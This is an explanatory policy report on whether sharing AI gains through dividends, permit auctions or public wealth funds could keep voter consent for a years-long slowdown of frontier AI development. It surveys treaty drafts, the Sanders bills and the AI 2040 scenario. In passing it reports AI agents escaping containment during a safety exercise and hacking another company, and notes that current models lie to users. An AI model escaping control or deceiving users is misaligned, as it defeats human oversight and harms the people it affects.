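# Sharing AI Gains to Keep Public Consent for a Sustained Capability Slowdown

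## What a capability slowdown is and why public consent to it could fade

A capability slowdown is a deliberate, enforced, years-long reduction in the pace of frontier development, the training and research aimed at building AI systems more capable than any that exist. Most people who want a slowdown fear that AI will advance faster than the methods for controlling it. Their main worry is superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction. They argue that governments already strictly control risks hundreds of times less likely.

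A slowdown gives safety researchers more time. Scher and colleagues think their treaty might have to hold for decades. A democratic government that held AI back for even a few years would face voters during that time, so it would need public consent. Consent here means voters' continued willingness to let the slowdown stand, as shown by how they vote, what they tolerate and what they tell pollsters. One idea for keeping that consent is an AI dividend, a regular cash payment to all citizens from money raised on AI. The payment would have to make up for what the slowdown takes away, and some forms of slowdown take away far more than others.

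### Building new systems and using existing ones

Deployment, the use of existing AI systems, can continue and spread while frontier development stands still, because it needs far less hardware. Training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). The finished model can then run on a cluster of only a few. A government can therefore prohibit the huge training runs and leave everyone free to run existing models.

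A slowdown that allows continued use of existing AI takes away no tool that voters already have, which matters a great deal to them. Coding assistants keep working after the law takes effect, businesses keep finding new uses for them, and the companies that sell them keep earning revenue from which a government might pay a dividend. Barnett recommends allowing continued use partly because it reduces political opposition to restraint as well as material losses.

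The separation can fail, though. Running a model good enough to automate AI research would speed up frontier development, so governments would also have to monitor how people use existing systems. They could not solve this by deleting the model, because no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett also considers what happens if states stop trusting each other's monitoring of chips. Their last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would end both the danger and the economic benefits of deployment.

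It is also hard to define which activities within a company a slowdown should limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the computing power that AI companies spend on improving capabilities, but exempting work to serve customers and some narrow safety and product work. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a loophole does more damage than an overbroad rule. They concede that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does. If deployment is exempt, companies will have reason to stretch the exemption.

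### The forms now proposed

The most fully worked-out form is a cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could gather more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025. The training cap is low enough that, by their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both released in 2025, exceeded it.

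A cap on compute alone would become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run at the legal limit two years from now would match the capability of a run today with 9 to 3,600 times as much compute, so both proposals also restrict some AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

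A second approach stops work until rules exist. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set up rules and review processes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's official summary, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

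The length of the pause depends on how quickly the agency gets to work. If officials wrote the rules in six months, the pause would be too short to count as a capability slowdown. If Congress underfunded the agency, the pause could last for years. It might also affect deployment. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," including the capacity to deceive humans, and Scher and colleagues point out that current models already lie to their users.

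An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The week the bill was unveiled, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States meant to stay ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some in the industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for something more measured.

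In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York had proposed a blunter measure. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacts safety legislation. New data centers serve customers as well as training runs, so a moratorium would slow both frontier development and the growth of deployment, and therefore the growth of any gains a government could share.

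The leading companies prefer limits that they agree among themselves. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories accept shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Altman and Brockman also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without these details, the proposal lacks the enforcement that a capability slowdown requires.

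In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for comparing models by how well they predict text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave each token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A cap would forbid developers to lower perplexity below an agreed level until they can understand and monitor their models better.

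Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and described the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss describes a model only after its first stage of training, so it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach the model to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In Lorica's account of Kaplan's reply, a cap on loss would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and to use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

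In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same base perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier as a whole (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

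Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a cap would still be worth having, with competent outside auditors. They worry more about what they call overhang, the buildup of better training methods that companies discover but are not allowed to use. Thieves can steal these methods, and a company released from the limit could use them to return very quickly to something close to the original trend. If voters tire of a slowdown in its third year and elect a government that ends it, the country could quickly lose much of the time it gained instead of resuming where it left off.

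The most extreme form of slowdown is a near-total halt. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, describes it as shutting down basically all AI development indefinitely, perhaps with exceptions for applications that people can be extremely confident are benign. He objects that such a halt may forbid the alignment research that a slowdown is supposed to allow time for. It would also be the hardest form to win public consent for, because existing products might need an exception.

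### Why consent could fade

If a slowdown prevents a catastrophe, such as superintelligence escaping control, nobody can show that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened, so a government cannot prove that its policy worked. But the public can see the drawbacks, such as a product that a company says it would have released, growth that came in below forecast, or news that a foreign laboratory has passed an American one.

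Barnett expects the most salient drawbacks of restraint to grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, even though the risks of going on would probably outweigh them. Salience is how much an issue affects a person's vote, regardless of which side they take. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, as most Americans do, and still vote based on their shrinking retirement account. Investors have paid for data centers on the assumption that capabilities will keep improving, so a slowdown would affect the markets early.

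Public consent could fade even over missed benefits that may never have arrived. AI companies can promise cures and conveniences from systems that do not yet exist, and no one can test these promises while the law forbids building the systems. Barnett adds that the companies will lobby, and could use their own systems to sway opinion. Allowing deployment of existing models helps maintain consent by sparing people any immediate loss, but it also weakens consent because every year of use makes people more dependent on AI and probably more curious about what the next model could do.

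Competition from rivals makes public consent harder to keep. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. After that, every foreign release would be an argument for ending the pause. That argument would be much weaker if both countries held back. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a simple model in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing looks sensible if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 points of extinction risk, so a country can easily prefer to wait. Voters who reason this way will accept restraint only as long as they believe the other side is restrained too, and they have no direct way of checking.

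Other forces could help sustain consent. Barnett names job losses and misuse of AI as things that could turn people against faster development. Visible harm could also do so. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that when Sanders first announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Existing systems would still be running during a slowdown and could cause more such incidents. No country has yet held back frontier development for years, so the expectation that consent would fade rests on reasoning about incentives, not on precedent.

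### The consent condition

The reasoning becomes easier to examine as an inequality. A voter backs the slowdown for another year if

D + S ≥ G

where D is the yearly dividend, S is the value the voter puts on the risk avoided, and G is the gain the voter thinks they forgo, all in dollars per year.

In an example with invented numbers, a voter would pay $2,000 a year for the added safety and believes that faster AI would have been worth $2,500 in the first year. Because a gap in technology compounds, the voter's estimate of the forgone gain then rises by 40% a year, while the value they place on safety stays the same.

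| Year | Gain believed forgone (G) | Value of risk avoided (S) | Smallest dividend that keeps consent | Does $1,000 suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $2,000 | $500 | Yes |
| 2 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 | No |
| 3 | $4,900 | $2,000 | $2,900 | No |

Without a dividend, restraint loses the voter's support immediately, because $2,000 is less than $2,500. A $1,000 payment keeps that support through the first year, with $500 to spare, but is too small after that. To keep the same voter's support, the government must pay $1,500 in the second year and $2,900 in the third.

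The required payment in this example depends heavily on how fast G grows. If G rose by 10% a year, the required payment in the third year would be $1,025, and a flat $1,000 would almost be enough. If S also grew by 40% a year, perhaps because accidents kept the danger in the news, the gap between G and S would be $500, then $700, then $980, and $1,000 would be enough for all three years. Persuading people that the risk is real can therefore reduce the payment needed. A voter who values safety at $4,000 needs no payment until the third year, while one who thinks there is no danger needs $2,500 in the first year. A government paying everyone the same amount has to set it for the people whose votes would tip the result.

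All three terms are beliefs. G can rise because a company made a good advertisement, and S can fall because nothing has gone wrong lately. D depends on how much of the payment voters notice and credit to the government. A voter who credits the government with only half of a $1,000 payment reaches exactly $2,500 in the first year, the bare minimum. A payment that nobody notices, because it comes as a line in a tax return or a slightly lower bill, counts as zero, and consent fails on the same day it would have failed with no dividend. A voter who expects the same check whether or not the slowdown continues also has no reason to count it.

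## The case that shared gains would keep a slowdown in place

An AI dividend could turn a slowdown from something voters put up with into something they would miss. A person who gets money every year because the government limits AI development has a reason to keep the limits, even when no recent accident has made the danger feel real. The argument has four premises:

1. Existing AI keeps producing economic gains while governments hold back frontier development.
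2. The government can capture part of those gains.
3. Voters credit the payment to the slowdown.
4. Those voters defend the slowdown when someone tries to end it.

Continued gains help meet the consent condition, D + S ≥ G, by funding the dividend, D, and reducing G, the gain voters think they forgo. If voters give no credit for the payment, it adds nothing to D. Meeting the condition is not enough to defend the slowdown, because voters who are content with it can still stay home on election day while companies and investors campaign to end it.

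The argument needs all four premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole argument would have a 41% chance. Evidence bears on each of them, some of it from policies that have nothing to do with AI:

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| Existing AI keeps producing gains | What companies and users earn from the models they already have |
| The government captures part of them | The sums that taxes, permit sales or a public wealth fund (a publicly owned pool of shares and other assets) could raise |
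| Voters credit the payment to the slowdown | Polls about AI, and whether households that got climate rebates connected them to the policy |
| Voters defend the slowdown | How people voted after governments compensated them for free trade or climate policy, and whether paid bans on drilling or logging lasted |

Polls about AI also test something the argument takes for granted, which is that the public wants restraint in the first place.

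### How Plan A works

The fullest version of the argument is *AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director and a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the analysis of the proposal to limit how well new AI models may predict text. The scenario follows the United States and China year by year as they delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this course Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

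In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a joint slowdown. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president proposes the deal in 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says China might accept because its leaders have similar fears about AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal depends on inspection. In the first year, as Hamamoto (2026) describes it in *What Is AI 2040?*, data center owners and chip makers publicly declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, both are confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. All new training stops during that year, but companies can keep running their existing models on hardware fitted with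 devices that would reveal any new training.

Research resumes in 2030, slowly and in public. Companies have to publish how they train their models, and the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on capability. Around 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, they stop raising the limit and wait for safety research to catch up.

The participating countries also cap growth in the production of computing power and robots at fourfold a year each. In 2032, this allows the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. AI-run industry has to stay inside special economic zones that all sides can monitor. Even with these caps, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with a normal rate of 3%.

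Companies want far more robots and chips than the caps allow, so the right to add one becomes valuable. The government sells a limited number of these rights in a permit auction. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Most of the money goes to American adults as a citizen's dividend, which starts at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. People in other countries get far less, $1,200 on average in 2032, which the team calls a concession to political reality.

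Finally, the deal gives both countries a reason to stay. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, exposed to China's military, and China builds its own in Canada, exposed to the US military. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

These rules tie the dividend to the slowdown more tightly than an ordinary tax on AI companies would. A government can tax AI profits without limiting AI, but a permit is worth money only while a cap makes it scarce. A candidate who promised to abolish the caps would therefore also be promising to end the checks, though a tighter cap could raise either more or less money. Leaving the deal would also destroy many of the data centers that help pay for the dividend. Voters could understand this without any opinion on AI safety, as long as they knew where their checks came from.

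But Plan A says little about whether existing AI could pay for a dividend. Its payments grow large because companies keep training better systems until the mid-2030s, so most of the money comes from AI that nobody has built yet.

Plan A's dividend also has a different main purpose, to replace wages. The share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, and Alexander introduces the dividend as voters' response to AI taking most white-collar work. Alexander attributes the political will for good policy to trustworthy AI advisers that help voters and politicians foresee the results of their choices, so even in Plan A, public consent doesn't depend on money alone.

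### The team's odds

The team does not expect Plan A to happen. Hamamoto reports that five of the six authors put its odds at 3% to 15%. All five thought a race at nearly full speed was the most likely course, with odds of 25% to 50%. A July interview with Kokotajlo, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the odds of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

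*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the team's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the Plan A agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The team's most optimistic author gives Plan A a 15% chance of happening, so the chance that it happens and stays healthy for a decade is about 8%.

These numbers don't directly measure public consent. A dividend can do little to bring about the deal. It could help the deal survive, but only against threats from voters, and Alexander's precedents for collapse mostly concern relations between governments. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, and a yearly check to American adults would probably not have saved it.

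### Plan S, the near-total halt

The scenario also includes Plan S, for "shut it all down." Governments ban training new models and researching better algorithms, and AI progress becomes at least ten times slower. Existing models keep running, and the amount of AI available to the public roughly doubles because the chips that used to train new models now serve customers. Of the team's plans, this one comes closest to the premise that existing AI can keep producing gains while frontier capabilities stop advancing.

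In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A because it is simpler, so well-meaning regulators who lack expertise would be less likely to botch it. The project still recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race, with less safety research done by then.

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who largely endorses Plan A, thinks Plan S would probably be less politically stable because the economy would grow much more slowly. McCluskey also thinks Plan A's $45,000 dividend would reduce some important political risks. This argument suggests that a government trying to sustain a slowdown should let AI advance enough to keep the public well paid.

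It also assumes that voters would rather have fast growth than keep their jobs. Under Plan A, most working Americans lose their jobs within a decade. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that people would accept this, and also calls 50% growth in a single year close to fantasy. Under Plan S, voters would miss out on a boom they had never experienced, and far more of them would still be working. If voters mostly fear losing their jobs, Plan S could be more stable, even with a much smaller dividend or none.

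### Whether today's AI could provide the gains

If frontier development stopped, any dividend would have to come from existing AI. The argument that existing AI could provide one starts with the gap between what current models can do and what people use them for.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI progress halted completely today, the next 20 years would bring a change comparable to the internet. Nobody has come close to exploring the software and businesses that people could build on current models. He added that when most people think about AI progress, they imagine only today's chatbots in wider use and companies that have had longer to learn how to work with them. If that is right, a halt would take away little that most voters expect, and G would be small from the start. G would grow if voters came to believe in the much larger gains that AI companies promise.

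In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger makes a similar argument about business. He writes that companies are years away from absorbing what current models can already do. Each AI developer gains less from racing while its spending on data centers keeps rising, but none can slow down alone without losing its position. An enforced slowdown would let revenue catch up with spending. Wenger also thinks it would be popular, because opposition to data centers is one of the few things the American left and right share.

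Wenger's proposal would limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each country could build. Those data centers would also have run existing models for customers, so the limit would slow the spread of current AI along with the race to build more capable AI. That would hold back some of the gains that would fund a dividend.

Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues against building AI with general human-level abilities and combines a halt with payments to the public. The essay holds that people have barely begun to use what current systems can do, and that narrower tools could deliver almost everything humanity wants from AI. Governments could tax AI companies, put part of the revenue into a fund that owns stock in those companies, and pay the public dividends. The essay admits that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this a real loss. Voters with a sick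 relative would feel that loss much more than others, and an equal payment to everyone would not make up for it.

All of these are informed guesses about the size of the gains. If businesses need years to absorb current models, the profits would also take years to arrive, and the dividend would be small at first. An internet-sized change spread over 20 years could transform the economy but still fund only a small dividend in the third year of a slowdown. Much of the internet's benefit also reached people as free services, which are hard to tax.

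A government could share some gains sooner without sending people money. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that, by some estimates, the leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research. Cutting that to about 10% would slow the race considerably, free chips for useful products and safety research, and lower prices. Customers would benefit within months. But people rarely credit the government for a cheaper subscription, so this would do more to compensate voters for their losses than to make them defend the slowdown.

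The gains also depend on when the slowdown starts. Scher and colleagues and Barnett would both let people keep using current AI, which Barnett expects would make restraint politically easier. A government can easily allow this while the systems in use are fairly safe. Once a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks monitoring would have to cover even small clusters of chips. A government that waited that long might have to take away tools that voters already relied on.

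Dependence on AI keeps growing in the meantime. Barnett writes that AI companions and personal assistants could build public support for continued development. Barnett also considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse and expects it to increase AI companies' political influence. So an early slowdown has two advantages with voters. It can let them keep everything they already have, and they have had less time to become attached to the idea of having more.

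### Objections to Plan A's politics

McCluskey worries that the cap on robots would split the American parties. Democrats might demand strict caps to protect jobs and Republicans loose ones to create wealth. This would be a serious problem for consent, because every election could reopen the questions of how much the country slows down and how much money there is to share, both of which depend on the caps. The caps would also be hard to negotiate with China, because a limit per person would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had.

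McCluskey proposes leaving robots out of the main deal and negotiating their cap a year or two later. That would simplify the first agreement but postpone revenue from robot permits, so the dividend might start smaller or later.

*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the scenario assumes the political transformation its policy depends on, even though it is meant to stress-test that policy. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post argued that if AI became the biggest issue of an election, candidates would compete to offer the simplest and most drastic answer, and that promising to take over the AI companies would beat promising a complicated treaty with China.

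*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long survey of the responses, replies that political change often looks impossible until it happens. It cites the pandemic, when governments closed much of the economy and handed out trillions in cash only months after both ideas would have seemed absurd. This is good evidence that a government can start paying people quickly in an emergency, but weaker evidence that a slowdown could last a decade, because those payments were temporary and the public expected the restrictions to end.

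The survey also reports an objection from Kyle Corbitt, one of the people who responded to Plan A. He could not see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in Canada, especially if they heard that the United States had picked their country as a soft target. The reply was that this would not be an especially hard part of the problem as long as the economics worked out. This is the dividend argument applied to one country, with Canadians accepting the risk if the money is good enough.

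The deal could also crash the stock market. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement called the crash and the industry's outcry one of the main political barriers to starting Plan A. The critic guessed that the crash would be 30% to 50% as large as the one that would follow if governments dismantled the whole AI chip supply chain. Another participant answered that the fall would be softer because investors would see a good chance of the pause ending soon. Wenger also expects a market correction, but argues that a managed one now is preferable to a worse one later, when the industry has borrowed more.

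The timing of the crash matters more for consent than its size. In the scenario, the deal and the training pause come in 2029, and the first dividend comes in 2032. Voters would go into the 2030 midterm elections having seen their retirement accounts fall and received no dividend. A government could pay an earlier dividend out of borrowing or general taxes, but that dividend would not depend on the caps, so voters would have less reason to connect it to the slowdown.

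Some people object to the restrictions themselves. The writer Ramez Naam sees Plan A as a recipe for authoritarianism and says it violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and guard against unreasonable searches. According to the survey, the plan tries hard to limit these powers, and people who raise this objection mostly doubt that superintelligence is coming. Naam does call the threat made up. A voter who agreed with him would put S near zero and count the lost freedom against the plan, so the dividend would have to make up for both.

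Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks this disagreement about the pace of AI is the main one. He is unsure which side is right, and suggests that they agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an engineered pandemic. If enough of them occurred within an agreed time, everyone would become more open to a slowdown. Both sides could sign, since skeptics expect the triggers never to occur and worriers expect that they will. A slowdown that began this way would have broader consent than a president could get by winning one election.

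The survey replies that nobody has the standing to make such an agreement or the power to enforce it, and that AI has already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction. This is a commitment problem, because a promise is hard to believe when the people who must keep it can later refuse. The dividend has the same problem, since a president who signs the deal in 2029 would be asking voters to accept immediate losses in return for checks that a different Congress would have to send.

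## The case that AI dividends would build support for speed

Plan A's dividend depends on a treaty that no government has signed. Politicians and AI companies published several simpler plans for sharing AI wealth in 2026, but hardly any of their sponsors had a slowdown in mind. Most wanted to protect people from job losses or make the public more willing to accept fast AI progress. A dividend designed for those purposes could weaken support for a slowdown. If the checks grow when AI companies grow, every year of slowdown costs voters money, which gives them another reason to end it.

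### What the 2026 proposals were for

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published on April 6, 2026, suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in "AI-driven economic growth." OpenAI offered its ideas for a period in which "we move toward superintelligence," not for a delay. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that the document also called for faster construction of the electrical grid, which would let companies train and run more AI.

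President Trump took up a version of the idea two months later, telling reporters on June 5 that the government might take stakes in the largest AI companies, which would make the public partners in the AI revolution and "make 'em rich." Sam Altman had been pushing the idea with the administration for about a year, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026). *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) quotes the political argument that if the American people can benefit from AI's success, they "will like it better." Trump had not yet made a decision, and eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest.

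Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, governments will probably have to support the incomes of a large part of the workforce. They could pay for this by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, or they could give everyone an investment account. In the same essay, he supports letting the government block the release of models that fail safety tests. But he expects "fast economic growth" to create the tax base for shared prosperity, and a slowdown would shrink that tax base.

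Alex Bores, a New York politician who announced an "AI Dividend" while running for Congress, describes it as an insurance policy. His *AI Is Moving Fast* lists three conditions that could start the payments: a sustained fall in the share of people in the labor force, a squeeze on wages in the affected industries, or fast AI-driven productivity growth without matching growth in jobs. The money would come partly from a tax on AI use, counted in tokens. The government would also receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. That price would be so high that the warrants paid off only if AI companies were wildly successful at replacing human labor.

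Bores supports AI regulation and co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* reported that some of the money would pay for independent oversight. But the dividend works like insurance, paying out when the damage happens. If a slowdown prevented mass job losses, the payments might never start and the warrants would probably expire worthless. Voters would then get nothing from the dividend during the years when a government most needed their patience.

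Liam Byrne, a British member of Parliament, makes the clearest attempt to win support for faster AI. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) treats American opposition to data centers, including Senator Sanders's call for a moratorium, as a warning to Britain. Only a quarter of British businesses were using AI in late 2025, and Byrne wants faster adoption. That requires public trust, and Byrne thinks voters are asking how they will benefit. The proposed National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of the profits when public money, infrastructure or data helps private companies create value. The government would in turn help companies build, for example by connecting them to the grid sooner.

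Byrne's fund would be a side payment, a transfer to win someone's agreement to a policy that would otherwise leave them worse off. Supporters of a slowdown want to use the same tool for the opposite purpose. The two aims are partly compatible, because Byrne mostly wants wider deployment, which a slowdown could allow. But the new data centers could train frontier models as well as serve British businesses.

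### Senator Sanders's wealth fund

Senator Sanders wants both a dividend and a pause. He called for a moratorium on data centers three months before he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, and he unveiled the bill to ban superintelligence three months after. The Act would transfer half the shares of the largest AI companies to the public, an idea that 69% of Americans supported in a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026).

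The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls this transfer a tax, which companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so the public would own half the company. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. If the company later issued 10 more shares to its employees, it would owe the public another 10.

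The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI hardware, advanced robots or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company with other lines of business, such as Google or Amazon, would have 90 days to split off its AI business.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the public's shares and put representatives on company boards. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Because the public would hold exactly half the votes, the commission could usually block a decision but could not force one through alone.

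Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Sanders's office puts the fund at $7 trillion and the first payments at more than $1,000 a person. But the bill lets later Congresses decide how much of the money goes out as checks, so a voter could not be sure of getting one. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, Sanders told reporters that the cash would come from dividends the companies pay shareholders, and conceded that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

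Bernie Sanders's bill to create an AI sovereign wealth fund would give the public some power to restrain AI companies. In his Senate office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says that Americans must be able to slow AI down. But the bill would also give people an income that depends on the companies' success. Sanders presents this as an advantage in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, since benefits to the public would grow along with the companies. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen*, observes that Trump and Sanders are backing the same instrument for very different ends. It would remain after either of them left office, and the next president could use it for the other's purpose.

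One clause in the bill would make it harder to slow the industry through the public's shares, because it bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. No laboratory wants to slow down unless its rivals do too, so the commission could help a slowdown most by voting for the same limit at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A company could argue in court that the bill forbids such votes. The commission could block a dangerous project at one company, but an industry-wide slowdown would probably need a separate law.

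### When the regulator owns shares

The main objection to these funds is that they would make the government a part-owner of the companies it is supposed to regulate. A strict safety rule can delay products, raise costs and lower a company's share price. If the government owns half the shares, it bears half of that loss, and the fund has less money for programs and dividend checks. Officials and voters would then both have a financial reason to accept weaker regulation.

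Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) make this case in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, although they share the senator's goals. In their example, the fund owns part of the chip maker Nvidia, and its stake doubles in value as the company grows from $5 trillion to $10 trillion. They expect the fund's managers would then support chip sales, at home and abroad, as eagerly as any private investor. A slowdown enforced by limiting chips would conflict with that interest.

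They also expect the government to suppress competition and push AI into uses it is not suited for. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects from the right that the government would have reasons to never let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one out of ordinary taxes. *How to share AI riches* (The Economist, June 11, 2026) likewise warned that politicians might hesitate to impose costly safety rules on companies the public owned, and might be happy to prop up struggling ones.

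Nathan Sanders and Schneier offer Norway as evidence. Its wealth fund, the largest in the world, owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that those stakes have not made the companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on the companies has held back government action on climate change. A writer in Prospect, a British magazine, adds that Norway still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic. But Norway had strong reasons to drill before the fund existed, including jobs and tax revenue, and many countries without such a fund also keep drilling. The example shows that a rich public fund can coexist with support for the industry that paid for it, but not how much of that support the fund caused.

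The companies' enthusiasm is a second reason for suspicion. Altman has offered 5% of OpenAI to a public fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. The Prospect writer thinks Altman may consider the shares worth giving up if doing so heads off rules that would slow OpenAI down or leads to a ban on Chinese competitors. Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect the owners to get back more in favorable policies than they give up in shares. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions other possible motives, such as pleasing Trump or winning government contracts, along with Altman's own explanation that Americans should get more of the gains.

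Defenders of public ownership first answer that the conflict already exists. The government taxes corporate profits, so it loses money when a safety rule makes a company less profitable, and it regulates companies anyway. The objection is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the plan. A 5% stake would add little to the Treasury's existing interest, while a 50% stake, held in a fund that people thought of as their own, would add a great deal.

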